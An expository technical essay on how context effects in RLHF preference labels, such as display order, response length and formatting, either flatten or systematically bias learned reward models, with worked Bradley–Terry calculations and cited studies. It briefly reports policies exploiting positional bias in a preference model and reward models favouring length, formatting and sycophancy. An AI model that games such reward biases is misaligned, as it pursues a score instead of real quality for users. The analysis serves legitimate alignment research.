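# When Context Effects Become Label Noise and When They Bias the Learned Reward

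## How comparisons become a reward, and what context adds to them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on judgments about its answers. Developers use it for goals that people can recognise more easily than define, such as a clear explanation or a suitable tone. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect preferences and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they optimize the first model, now called the policy, to produce responses that score highly.

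The preferences are mostly comparisons. A judge, who may be a person or another language model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The recorded choice is a preference label. A label carries little information because, as Lambert points out, the chosen response need not be correct, only better than the alternatives shown. The choice also depends partly on context effects, which are influences other than the quality of the two responses. For example, a judge may favor the response that appears first, the longer response, or one shown beside something much worse.

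Some context effects cancel out when developers fit a score to the labels. Others do harm because they become part of the score, which the policy learns to pursue. Developers can't count on noticing this. In the experiments of *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to detect that their preferences had been swapped, and reward models trained on the resulting unstable labels showed no visible change in the standard evaluation metrics.

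### The Bradley–Terry model and its temperature

Suppose a user asks how to reset a router. A concise response lists only the four steps. A padded response gives the same steps with an introduction, some background on routers and a closing summary. Assume their true rewards are 1.0 and 0.6. The background helps some readers a little, but the concise response is better overall.

Most reward models turn such differences into choice rates with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams from match results. For two responses A and B with scores r_A and r_B, the chance that a judge chooses A is

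P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The log-odds of choosing A (the logarithm of A's chance divided by B's) equal A's score minus B's. A has a 50% chance of being chosen if the scores are equal, and a 73% chance if its score is 1 higher. The concise response scores 0.4 higher than the padded one, so judges who follow the formula choose it 60% of the time. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between scores.

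The model often includes a temperature T, which divides the gap before it enters the formula. At temperature 2, a gap of 1 counts as 0.5, and the choice rate falls from 73% to 62%. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the temperature to make simulated judges noisier. In its example, judges label a pair correctly 90% of the time at temperature 1 but 75% of the time at temperature 2. Some papers, such as *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), use the inverse of T and call it a rationality parameter.

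Choices alone can't separate the temperature, T, from the size of the rewards, because doubling both leaves every choice rate unchanged. To estimate both, one has to fix the scale of the rewards by a further rule, as *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) does. The usual reward model fixes T at 1, so if the judges are noisier than that, the fitted gaps between rewards come out smaller.

The Bradley–Terry model already allows for a good deal of inconsistency. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes this inconsistency as annotator error. Each response has a fixed true value, but each annotator misjudges each response by some amount and picks the one that then looks better. If the difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, the result is exactly the formula above.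 The formula therefore covers errors that are equally likely to favour either response, but it doesn't account for a steady lean toward the first slot or the longer text, which moves the centre of the curve away from zero.

### Fitting the score and optimizing the policy

Developers fit the scores by minimizing a logistic loss. For each label, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores assign to the judge's choice. Each label therefore raises the score of the chosen response and lowers the score of the rejected one, and the adjustment is largest when the scores had favored the rejected response.

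If every response took part in many comparisons, one could estimate each score separately. Public leaderboards come close to that. Sun and colleagues cite a chatbot arena with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. In reward modelling, a given response is usually compared only once, so its score has to be estimated from features it shares with other responses. The simplest version is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. In practice a neural network replaces the linear formula, but the scores still depend on shared features. A context effect on how judges rate one long response therefore affects the score of every other long response, including those that no judge has read.

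The last step uses the scores to train the model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard formulation, in which training looks for the policy with the highest average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The weaker the penalty, the more strongly training favors high-scoring responses, and when the penalty is weak enough, even a small gap in reward can move a large amount of probability from one response to another.

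Sun and colleagues argue that the reward only needs to put responses in the right order, since the purpose is to find the good ones. This standard is lenient enough to accept a reward model that halves all the gaps between its scores, but not one that scores the padded response above the concise one.

### The context shift

A disturbed judgment needs one more term. Write Δ for the reward gap, the true quality difference between the two responses in log-odds units, and z for the context shift, the amount that context adds. The log-odds of the choice are then

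Δ + z.

This is a simplified version of the model in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), which multiplies the reward gap by a factor for how closely the judge attends to the comparison, then adds a term for order, salience and default leanings. If the attention factor is the same for every comparison, it only rescales the reward, as a temperature would, and we can set it to 1. If it varies between comparisons, the form Δ + z still holds, but z depends on the size of the gap.

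The simplest example of the context shift z is display order. Let b be the order effect, the log-odds advantage of the response shown first. Then z is +b when a response is shown first and −b when the same response is shown second. With relative length, the shift goes to the longer response, regardless of display order.

The third example is a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of the others, which makes that other option look better. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the classic experiment, which Huber and colleagues devised in 1982. One group chooses between two comparable brands, and a second group chooses from those two plus a third that is inferior to one of them but not to the other. The effect appears when the first group prefers one brand and the second group prefers the other, which is the one superior to the decoy. In the router case, the decoy might be a response that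 is longer than the padded one but gives less background. It is worse than the padded response on both counts but still gives more background than the concise one.

Decoys can affect data made of pairs because the pairs often come from longer lists. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, judges ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the developers split every ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and each pair goes into training without the other seven responses.

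With some invented sizes for the shifts, the router comparison comes out as follows. Positive values favour the concise response.

| Situation | Δ | z | Log-odds | Judges choosing the concise response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context effect | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Concise response first, b = 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.5 | 0.9 | 71% |
| Concise response second, b = 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 48% |
| Lean of 0.6 toward the longer response | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 45% |
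| Decoy that lifts the padded response by 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 52% |

People who build judges know about the first two of these. A widely used prompt for language-model judges, which Lambert reprints, includes instructions to avoid position biases and not to let length influence the evaluation. These instructions may not work, so their effect has to be measured.

A more basic objection to writing Δ + z is that Δ may not exist. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on decades of psychology to argue that people often construct a preference when asked for it, out of whatever is salient just then. Xing defines the target as the evaluation a person would reach after processing all the relevant information. This definition is clear, but nobody can observe that evaluation directly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* still allows that an annotator who picks A over B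 in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference, and that training on it can be defensible. On this reading, the preference is the average over contexts. That works for display order, because one can show the same pair both ways round. It works much less well for length, because the padded response is longer than the concise one in every comparison, so there is no other context to average over.

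### Noise, bias and the pseudo-true reward

A standard reward model takes in a prompt and one response and returns one number. Its inputs don't include the slot in which the response appeared, the length of the rival response or the rest of the screen. The training loss compares the scores of two responses, but the model computes each score separately. The effect of z can therefore only remain as unexplained scatter in the labels or enter the scores as though it were a property of the responses. Dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid this problem. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the policy directly on the labels, keeps the same Bradley–Terry link between choices and reward differences, as Xing notes.

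Collecting more labels doesn't guarantee that the fit recovers the true rewards. With unlimited labels, sampling noise disappears and the fit approaches a definite set of scores. If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, these are the true rewards, up to a constant. If it doesn't, they are the pseudo-true reward, the scores whose predicted choice rates are closest overall to the real ones. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) define "closest" precisely in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* The fit minimizes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between predicted and actual choice rates, weighting each pair by how often the data compare it. The pseudo-true reward therefore depends on the choice of comparisons as well as on what judges think of the responses.

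For a single pair, one reward gap can match one choice rate exactly. When judges favor length as in the table, they choose the concise response 45% of the time, so the pseudo-true reward puts the padded response 0.2 ahead. When order is the only disturbance and each response comes first half the time, the two rates of 71% and 48% average to 59%, which gives a gap of just under 0.4.

These two outcomes illustrate a general distinction. *Flattening* shrinks the fitted reward gaps toward zero without changing their signs. It has the same effect as a higher temperature, and the concise response stays ahead unless the gap shrinks all the way to zero. A *reward shift* is an amount that the fit adds to the reward of every response with a given feature. If the feature is padding and the amount exceeds 0.4, the padded response overtakes the concise one. A context effect counts as noise if it only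 flattens the pseudo-true reward, and as bias if it leaves a reward shift there. In everyday usage, a judge who always leans toward the first slot is biased, but under this definition that systematic lean may only be noise for the reward.

One pair is often not enough to distinguish flattening from a reward shift. Adding the decoy from the table reduces the gap between the concise and the padded response from 0.4 to 0.1. Either flattening by a factor of four or a reward shift of 0.3 in favour of padding would produce that change. A pair in which the padded response is truly better by 0.4, for example, would distinguish them, because flattening would also cut that gap to 0.1, while the shift would widen it to 0.7.

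Even this test requires knowing the true gaps, which the labels don't reveal. Xing proves that for any set of rewards, some choice of context terms reproduces the observed choice rates exactly. The 45% in the table could come from judges who know the concise response is better but favor longer responses, or from judges with no such bias who find the padded response better by 0.2. Arguments about context effects therefore need evidence besides the labels, such as how the data came about or what happens when an experimenter changes the context but keeps the responses fixed.

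There are three competing views of how context effects influence the learned reward. The most reassuring is that randomizing the display order leaves only noise, because an order effect then helps each response as often as it hurts it. A second is that an effect tied to a feature of the responses, such as a preference for longer ones, persists however much the order is shuffled and becomes part of the reward. A third, more sceptical view is that noise itself can put responses in the wrong order if it is stronger in some comparisons than in others, or if the comparisons are too sparse to correct one another.

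## The case for noise: random order flattens the reward but keeps each pair's winner

The first view relies on developers' ability to randomize which response a judge sees first. This works even if the order effect is large. When a judge picks the first of two equally good responses nine times out of ten, random order ensures that neither response gains an advantage on average. The order effect still changes the size of the fitted reward gap, and a short calculation gives the amount.

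### Averaging over the two orders

Take a response whose true reward exceeds its rival's by Δ, and a judge with order effect b. Write σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) for the function that turns log-odds into a probability. The judge picks the response with probability σ(Δ + b) when it comes first and σ(Δ − b) when it comes second. If both orders are equally likely, the overall choice rate is

½[σ(Δ + b) + σ(Δ − b)].

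A Bradley–Terry fit to this one pair converts the rate back into log-odds. Over a common denominator, the response's rate has the numerator e^(2Δ) + e^Δ cosh b, and its rival's rate has 1 + e^Δ cosh b, where cosh b is the average of e^b and e^(−b). Dividing the first by the second and cancelling a factor of e^Δ gives

fitted gap = log[(cosh b + e^Δ) / (cosh b + e^(−Δ))].

When Δ is zero, the numerator and denominator of the fraction are equal, so the fitted gap is zero and two equally good responses get equal rewards, however strongly the judge favours one slot. When Δ is positive, the numerator is larger, so the fitted gap is positive and the better response gets the higher reward for any finite b. Because cosh b is the same for b and −b, favouring the second slot has the same effect as favouring the first by the same amount.

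Random order shrinks the fitted gap. Near Δ = 0, the fitted gap rises with slope 2 / (1 + cosh b) = 1 − D², so close pairs lose a fraction D² of their gap. Here D = tanh(b/2) is the judge's first-slot preference, the share of first-slot choices minus the share of second-slot choices between equally good responses. When e^Δ is much larger than cosh b, the fitted gap is about Δ − log cosh b, so lopsided pairs lose a nearly constant amount, log cosh b.

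For b = 2, the judge picks the first of two equally good responses 88% of the time, D is 0.76, and 1 − D² is 0.42. The concise and padded router answers have the smallest gap in the table.

| True gap Δ | Better response chosen when first | Chosen when second | Average | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 92% | 17% | 54% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 99% | 73% | 86% | 1.83 |
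| 6 | over 99.9% | 98% | 99% | 4.68 |

The gap shrinks because the order effect is symmetric in log-odds, but random order averages probabilities. With a true gap of 1 and no order effect, the judge would choose the better response 73% of the time. Putting that response first raises the rate by 22 points to 95%, while putting it second lowers the rate by 46 points to 27%. The increase is smaller than the decrease because the rate can't exceed 100%.

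The result resembles a higher temperature, though no single temperature fits every row. A gap near zero shrinks as it would at a temperature of 2.4, and a gap of 3 as it would at 1.6. Mild order effects hardly shrink the gap, because the slope 1 − D² is roughly 1 − b²/4. An order effect of 0.5, the size in the earlier router example, shrinks a close pair's gap by only 6%.

A reward model fits many pairs at once. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study this case in *OSCAR* for language models used as judges. They hold the quality scores fixed and fit only how strongly quality affects the judge's choices overall. They prove that if the order is balanced and the fit ignores it, the fitted strength is above zero but below the true value. In their worked example, with quality gaps spread evenly between −1 and 1, the fitted strength falls from 1 to 0.08 as b grows from 0 to 4. Showing the judge every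 pair in both orders and averaging the two verdicts doesn't prevent this shrinkage, since it produces the same average choice rate.

### Which shifts behave this way

The argument also applies beyond display order. Suppose the context shift z on a given pair varies between judgments, and a shift of any size is equally likely to favour either response. If we group the judgments by the size of the shift, half of each group has +z and half has −z, which is the display-order problem with b equal to z. Each group's choice rate for the better response lies between 50% and the rate that the true gap alone would produce, and so does the average over all groups. So *any shift distributed symmetrically around zero, given the pair, flattens the fitted gap and keeps its sign.* Near equal quality, the slope is the average of 1 − tanh²(z/2) over the shifts.

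The rule holds for pools of judges who lean toward different slots. Opposite leanings don't cancel the flattening, because it depends only on the size of each lean. The rule also holds for a judge whose standards drift with whatever came just before in the queue, as long as the drift favours either response equally often and by equal amounts. It still holds if the shift depends on the quality gap between the responses. For example, a judge might favour the first slot mainly when two responses look about equally good, which would flatten close pairs more than others but keep every pair's winner.

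The rule requires the effect to be symmetric given the pair, not just across the dataset. If the better response is the longer one in exactly half of a dataset's pairs, a preference for longer responses is symmetric across that dataset. But in the router pair, it favours the padded response every time, so the rule doesn't apply.

Random order doesn't guarantee a symmetric shift either, unless going first helps both responses equally. Suppose it adds 0.2 to the log-odds of the concise answer but 1.2 to those of the padded one, perhaps because judges who read the long text first treat it as the standard for completeness. Judges then choose the concise answer 65% of the time when it comes first and 31% when it comes second. The average is 48%, so the padded answer wins even though the order is random.

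The balance must also hold within each comparison. Liu and colleagues point out that equal totals for each position across a dataset don't ensure this. If concise answers always came first in questions about hardware and second in questions about cooking, the totals could match while the order effect rewarded brevity in one subject and padding in the other.

Even a modest imbalance in presentation order can substantially distort the fitted reward. In another of Liu and colleagues' calculations, the order effect is 1 and the better response comes first in 40% of comparisons. The fitted strength drops from 1 to 0.528, whereas a balanced order would give about 0.8. When the order is balanced, the error grows only with the square of the order effect, so a small effect does very little harm, but an imbalance can make the error grow in direct proportion to the effect.

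The case for noise also requires a reward model that scores each response separately. Some developers instead train a preference model, which reads both responses together and predicts the winner. Because it reads them in order, it can learn the judge's bias toward one position. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained a preference model with the order randomized. Some positional bias remained, and they found that online RLHF, in which the policy keeps generating new responses for the preference model to compare, could easily exploit it. They therefore ran every pair through the model in both orders and took the winner from the sign of the difference.

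### Flipped labels

A familiar way to model noisy data is to assume that every label has the same chance of being wrong. If a fraction ε of labels flip at random, the choice rate for the better response becomes

½ + (1 − 2ε)(σ(Δ) − ½).

Setting this equal to the order-averaged rate gives the flip rate that would do the same damage to a given pair:

ε = (cosh b − 1) / (2(cosh b + cosh Δ)).

For b = 2, the equivalent flip rate is 29% near equal quality, 26% at a gap of 1 and 10% at a gap of 3. An order effect changes fewer labels when there is a clear winner, because a large quality difference can outweigh the bias toward a slot, whereas random flips occur regardless of quality. Flipping 29% of all labels would cap every fitted gap at about 0.9, since even a perfect response would lose 29% of its comparisons. An order effect imposes no such cap. At zero gap the equivalent flip rate is D²/2,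 which stays below one half for any finite b, so wrong labels never outnumber right ones.

This comparison makes experiments with flipped labels a fairly strict test of the first view. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) took four public preference datasets and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a growing, randomly selected share of the pairs. They then trained reward models on the altered data, starting from language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that performance held until 30–40% of the labels were flipped, on evaluation data from the same datasets and on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models.

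The detailed figures are somewhat less favorable. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy, and 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset stayed above 90%. The worst result came from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Guessing gets half the pairs right, so keeping 78.9% of peak accuracy can mean losing most of the gain from training. If the peak were 70%, for instance, accuracy would fall to about 55%.

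As the flip rate rose, the probabilities that the reward models assigned to the better response clustered around 50% long before the models' choice of winner changed. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities stray from actual frequencies, fell from 0.183 without added noise to 0.086 with 30% flips, possibly because the original predictions were overconfident. Shen and colleagues conclude that label noise mostly makes the predictions less certain (that is, flattens them) and seldom reverses them.

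For nearly equal responses, a 30% flip rate corresponds to an order effect of about 2.1, which leads a judge to pick the first of two equally good responses about 89% of the time. A 40% flip rate corresponds to an effect of about 2.9, which raises that figure to about 95%. If the two kinds of noise are comparable, a reward model should usually rank pairs correctly even when its labels come from a judge with a severe order effect.

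### The price in labels

Flattening makes the data less informative. For two responses of nearly equal quality, a gap of Δ shifts the choice rate away from 50% by about Δ/4. An unrecorded order effect multiplies this shift by 1 − D². The random scatter stays the same because each label is still close to 50/50. The number of labels needed to detect a shift is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so the order effect multiplies that number by 1 / (1 − D²)², which is about 5.7 for b = 2.

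Developers need fewer labels if they record the slot and include it in the fit. When a judge usually picks the first response, the fit can then treat a choice of the second as strong evidence. Within each slot, the gap still moves the choice rate by only (1 − D²)Δ/4, but the slot explains much of the labels' variation, so their variance falls by the same factor of 1 − D². The fit therefore needs 1 / (1 − D²) times as many labels as it would without an order effect, or about 2.4 times as many. Developers don't need to know b in advance, because estimating it requires almost no extra labels when the responses are near equal quality and the order is balanced. A true gap raises the response's choice rate in both slots, while an order effect raises one rate and lowers the other, so the two are easy to tell apart.

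If a close pair needs 100 labels from a judge with no order effect, it needs about 240 from a judge with b = 2 when the fit includes the order, and about 570 when it doesn't. No analysis can reduce the 240 to 100, because a judge who mostly follows the slot gives little information about quality. For a mild order effect of 0.5, the same pair needs about 106 labels when the fit includes the order and 113 when it doesn't, a difference that many projects would not notice.

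Some theory supports treating noise as a loss of efficiency. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how much true reward a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons. In their model, the gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number, until the limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point determines the gain instead. Bradley–Terry noise does not change the form of this law. The noise scale, which works like the temperature, affects only a constant that multiplies the guaranteed gain, and this effect disappears as the data and the permitted movement grow.

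Losing labels does fairly little harm because the number of comparisons enters through a logarithm. If an unrecorded order effect of 2 made the 300,000 comparisons in their largest dataset worth only about 53,000 clean ones, the square root of the logarithm would fall by about 7%. This estimate is rough because an order effect isn't quite the same as a temperature. Their guarantee also depends on a favorable design, which compares every response in a fixed set with every other and scores each by the share of comparisons it wins. Errors average out well under those conditions, but most preference datasets compare a response only once, and the third view starts from that difference.

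### The test on language-model judges

Liu and colleagues tested the factor 1 − D² on real judges. Their main dataset contains verdicts from 18 language models on 990 questions, and each question compares answers from two of 45 candidate models. They give every judge a sensitivity, which measures how strongly a quality gap moves that judge's log-odds. Sensitivity is the inverse of temperature, so flattening should make it too low.

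They used 594 of the questions to estimate the candidates' quality and to measure each judge's order effect, the latter from cases where the judge saw the same two answers in both orders. On 198 other questions, they kept those quality scores fixed and estimated each judge's sensitivity twice, first without an order term and then with the order effect measured earlier. If the theory is right, the first estimate divided by the second should be close to 1 − D².

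The observed ratios closely matched the predicted ones across 15 judges. Their logarithms had a correlation of 0.99, and the observed ratios were on average 1.03 times the predicted ones (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.08). Fourteen of the 15 sensitivity estimates rose when the fit included the order. For Meta's Llama-4-Scout, the estimate rose from 0.36 to 0.67.

As the theory predicts, averaging the verdicts from the two orders didn't undo the flattening. The median judge kept 93% of the sensitivity found with an order term, but Llama-4-Scout kept only 54%.

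Since 1 − D² follows from algebra, the test checks whether the assumptions behind it describe actual judges. The close match suggests that a lean of constant size in log-odds is a good approximation for these 15 judges. It doesn't establish that the adjusted sensitivities are correct, because nobody knows the true quality of the answers and the scores come from the same panel.

The three judges missing from the comparison also limit what one can conclude. GLM-4.5-Air had an observed ratio of zero, which has no logarithm to plot. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Mixtral-8x7B had sensitivities of zero even after the adjustment, so their ratios were undefined. The DeepSeek model picked the first answer in more than 99% of its judgments on swapped pairs. If its D is about 0.98, theory predicts that a close pair keeps only 4% of its gap, and that a fit without an order term needs over 600 times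 as many labels. Keeping the better response ahead then has little practical value. It is also unclear whether the two judges with zero sensitivity responded to quality at all.

### Older forms of the argument

In 1977 Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model to include the order within each pair, and one would add b to a fit the same way today. The flattening caused by leaving b out is an example of logistic non-collapsibility. Liu and colleagues explain that averaging over one predictor in a logistic model can change the coefficient of another, even when the two are independent. Gail, Wieand and Piantadosi described the problem for randomized experiments in 1984. Randomizing the order makes slot independent of quality, but leaving slot out of the model can still shrink the estimated effect of quality.

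Research on search engines showed early on that randomizing the order preserves each pair's winner. People click on the top result partly because it is at the top. In a user study of Google, participants clicked on the top result 7 times out of 20 and on the second result 4 times, even though experts had judged the second one more relevant. An earlier remedy treated a click as a preference for that result over the ones the user had skipped above it. These preferences always contradict the displayed order, so a learner could satisfy all of them by reversing the ranking.

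In 2006, Radlinski and Joachims proposed FairPairs in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*. The method groups neighbouring results into pairs and swaps the results in each pair with 50% probability. A click on the lower result counts as a vote for it over the one above. FairPairs compares two results by how often each is clicked in the lower position, so both face the same disadvantage.

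Radlinski and Joachims prove that the more relevant result has the higher expected click rate under two assumptions. The first is that clicks depend on how relevant the results are, not on which documents they are. The second is that making a result more relevant raises its click rate by more than the same improvement in the result above it would. The proof uses no logistic formula, so it gives the direction of a preference under weaker assumptions than the Bradley–Terry calculation, but it does not give the preference's size. They also show that, given enough data on every pair, a learner that minimizes ranking errors will find the ideal ranking if one exists.

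They tested the method for about three months on a search engine for roughly 350,000 academic articles, with users who didn't know about the experiment. To create pairs with a likely winner, they sometimes swapped the result ranked fiftieth with one of the top eight. In the lower position of a pair, the fiftieth result drew significantly fewer clicks than results from the original top five. This matched expectations, although the experiment had no expert ratings of its own to confirm that the fiftieth result was worse.

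Radlinski and Joachims also noted a problem that swapping doesn't solve. Users see only a short abstract of each result before they click, and a less relevant document with a misleadingly attractive abstract may get more clicks than a more relevant one. The abstract moves with the document, so it has the same appeal in either position.

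## The case for bias: relative length becomes a reward for length

A misleading abstract stays appealing in either position because its appeal comes from the document itself. Length is also a property of the response, so a judge who tends to prefer longer text favors the padded router answer in both orders.

Suppose this lean is worth 0.7 in log-odds, slightly more than in the earlier table. If the concise response is truly better by 0.4, the log-odds of judges choosing it are 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, so they choose it 43% of the time. A Bradley–Terry fit then scores it 0.3 below the longer response instead of 0.4 above. If the same judges also have an order effect of 2 and see the pair in random order, the fitted gap shrinks to 0.13. The longer response still scores higher because random order doesn't change the sign of the gap, which the lean has already reversed.

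### A lean in proportion to length

The simplest case is a lean that grows in proportion to the difference in length. Let L be a response's length in words and γ the log-odds that judges add for each extra word. The log-odds of choosing A over B are then

(r_A − r_B) + γ(L_A − L_B) = (r_A + γL_A) − (r_B + γL_B).

The right-hand side is a difference between two scores, one for each response, as in the Bradley–Terry model. With unlimited labels, a sufficiently flexible fit therefore approaches r + γL, the true reward plus a multiple of length. Xing proves more generally that if a context term equals the difference between two amounts, one for each response, Bradley–Terry scores can represent it perfectly, and those amounts become part of the learned reward.

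Suppose the concise answer has 60 words, the padded one has 200, and γ is 0.005. The lean is still 140 × 0.005 = 0.7, as before. Adding γ times length to each true reward gives fitted scores of 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3 for the concise answer and 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 for the padded one. A 400-word answer with a true reward of zero would score 2.0, higher than either, even if no judge had ever read it.

The usual fit statistics would not reveal the problem. The model is well calibrated because its predicted choice rates match the real ones. Its accuracy on held-out labels is as high as any model can achieve, because the same judges produced those labels with the same bias. A reward model that had learned the true rewards would score worse on both measures. It would predict that judges choose the concise response 60% of the time, when they actually choose it 43% of the time, so it would disagree with the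 majority on that pair.

More labels only make the wrong answer more certain. With 100 labels on the router pair, the concise response still wins a majority by chance about 5% of the time. With 1,000 labels, that probability falls to roughly one in a million.

### A fixed bonus for the longer response

Judges may instead add a fixed bonus c to whichever response is longer, whether by one sentence or by a page. The bonus depends on the comparison, since the same response gets it when paired with a shorter one but not when paired with a longer one. A model that scores each response separately still learns a version of this effect.

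Suppose judges compare three equally good responses, one short, one medium and one long, and see each pair equally often. In every comparison, the log-odds favor the longer response by c. No set of scores can reproduce this, because if the medium response scores c above the short one and the long one scores c above the medium one, the long one scores 2c above the short one, but judges favor it by only c.

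The fit has to compromise. Xing proves that when the log-odds are small, the Bradley–Terry fit is close to a least-squares fit to the log-odds. With every pair compared equally often, each response's score is then its average log-odds against the whole set, counting zero against itself:

- long: (c + c + 0) / 3 = 2c/3
- medium: (c − c + 0) / 3 = 0
- short: (−c − c + 0) / 3 = −2c/3

The fit turns a purely relative effect into an absolute reward for length. The fitted gap between neighbors in length is 2c/3, smaller than the gap in judges' preferences, and the fitted gap between the short and long responses is 4c/3, larger than the gap in judges' preferences. For c = 0.7, the long, medium and short responses score about 0.47, 0 and −0.47.

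The overstated gap can make the learned reward rank two responses in the opposite order from most judgments. In an example with c still at 0.7, the short response has a true reward of 0.8, the medium one 0.4 and the long one 0. Judges choose the short response over the long one 52% of the time, because its lead of 0.8 exceeds the bonus. The fitted reward is still 0.13 higher for the long response, because judges also choose the medium response over the short one, and the long one over the medium one, more than half the time.

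With more than three lengths, the same calculation gives each response a reward for length equal to the share of responses shorter than it minus the share longer, all multiplied by c. Across a large pool, the reward rises by almost 2c from the shortest response to the longest. It rises steeply where many responses have similar lengths and levels off among unusually long ones.

Actual reward models show a curve of roughly that shape. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from response length alone. The predicted score rose almost linearly for short responses, flattened for longer ones, and in some cases fell slightly for the longest. Either a fixed bonus or the diminishing value of extra text could produce the flattening, so the curve alone doesn't show how the judges behaved.

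Unlike the proportional lean, a fixed bonus makes the three comparisons inconsistent with one another, so the fitted reward can't match them all exactly. The misfit is small. At c = 0.7, Xing's formula for the information lost in such a fit gives about 0.01 bits per label, out of a possible 1 bit.

### Length and format in real labels

Longer responses win more often in preference data. In the Anthropic test set that Zhao and colleagues used, the chosen response was the longer one in 58% of pairs, so a rule that always picked the longer response would be 58% accurate. That 58% includes both responses that won because they contained more useful material and responses that won because they looked thorough.

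*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language-model judges on the same pairs of responses. Five models answered 243 instructions in seven languages, which gave 2,205 usable pairs. Annotators recorded which response was better, and twelve language models judged every pair in both display orders. The language-model judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time on average, against 60.2% for people, and ten of the twelve chose it more often than people did. Because the judges saw each pair in both orders, a preference for one display position can't explain the difference.

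The excess depended on how much the lengths differed. On overall quality, the language models chose the longer response 0.2 points less often than people when the lengths were within 25% of each other, but 9.1 points more often when one response was at least twice as long. By language, the excess was between 7.5 and 8.9 points in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu, but slightly negative in Hindi and Yoruba. Mikhailov and colleagues caution that length and content vary together in their pairs, so the figures don't isolate an effect of wordiness. Human choices are also an imperfect benchmark, since people may have a length bias of their own.

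These results fit a preference for longer responses that grows with the length difference better than they fit a fixed bonus. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of having people assess quality, human choices were instead compatible with judges who respond more to which output is longer than to how much longer it is. In *Cheems* (2025), which uses Chinese preference data, people and GPT-4o both tended to favor the longer response when the difference was moderate. When the difference became very large, people tended to prefer the shorter one, though this effect was not pronounced. Probably no single curve describes all judges, and each of these curves would lead the reward model to learn a different relationship between length and reward.

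Length and quality were also hard to separate in *JudgmentBench*, which compared outputs constructed at different levels of quality. The better output was longer in 99.3% of the original human comparisons, and annotators picked the better output 66.9% of the time. Almost any mixture of judging by quality and by length could have produced that rate. Twelve returning annotators then made 300 further judgments between the excellent output and a new, longer version of the weaker one, but *JudgmentBench* concludes that this comparison does not separate length bias from quality either.

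Experiments with purpose-built pairs can separate length from completeness more cleanly. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five language models on 50 pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other with no new facts, and on pairs in which the longer response was more complete. A judge that responds only to length would pick the longer response in both sets. The Claude model instead leaned slightly toward the shorter response in the expanded pairs, with a bias score of −0.12, and picked the more complete response 96% of the time in the others. All five judges could recognize completeness when the more complete response was also longer. A preference for longer text is therefore not universal among language models, and a judge that often picks longer responses may do so because they are more complete.

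Format is easier to isolate, because one can remove bold type or bullet points without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built 200 pairs of responses for each of several formats, and the responses in each pair differed only in format. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the version with bold text had a win rate of 89.5%, counting ties as half a win. The rate was 75.75% for lists and 86.75% for emojis. These rates are hard to attribute to substance, although bold headings and lists can make an answer easier to read.

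The direction of such biases varies. One open reward model in the same tests favored bold text in 95.5% of pairs but emojis in only 15%. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined whether preference models rely on length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It found that the models were significantly skewed toward these features and differed greatly from human preferences. It also examined biases in the training data as a source of both problems.

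Zhang and colleagues also measured how much biased data it takes to change a reward model. They removed the examples containing the format under study from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the response with the format always won. The results for two formats were as follows.

| Training data | Win rate for bold text | Win rate for lists |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered data only | 57.5% | 51.0% |
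| 0.14% added pairs for that format | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% added pairs for that format | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% added pairs for that format | 88.0% | 77.5% |

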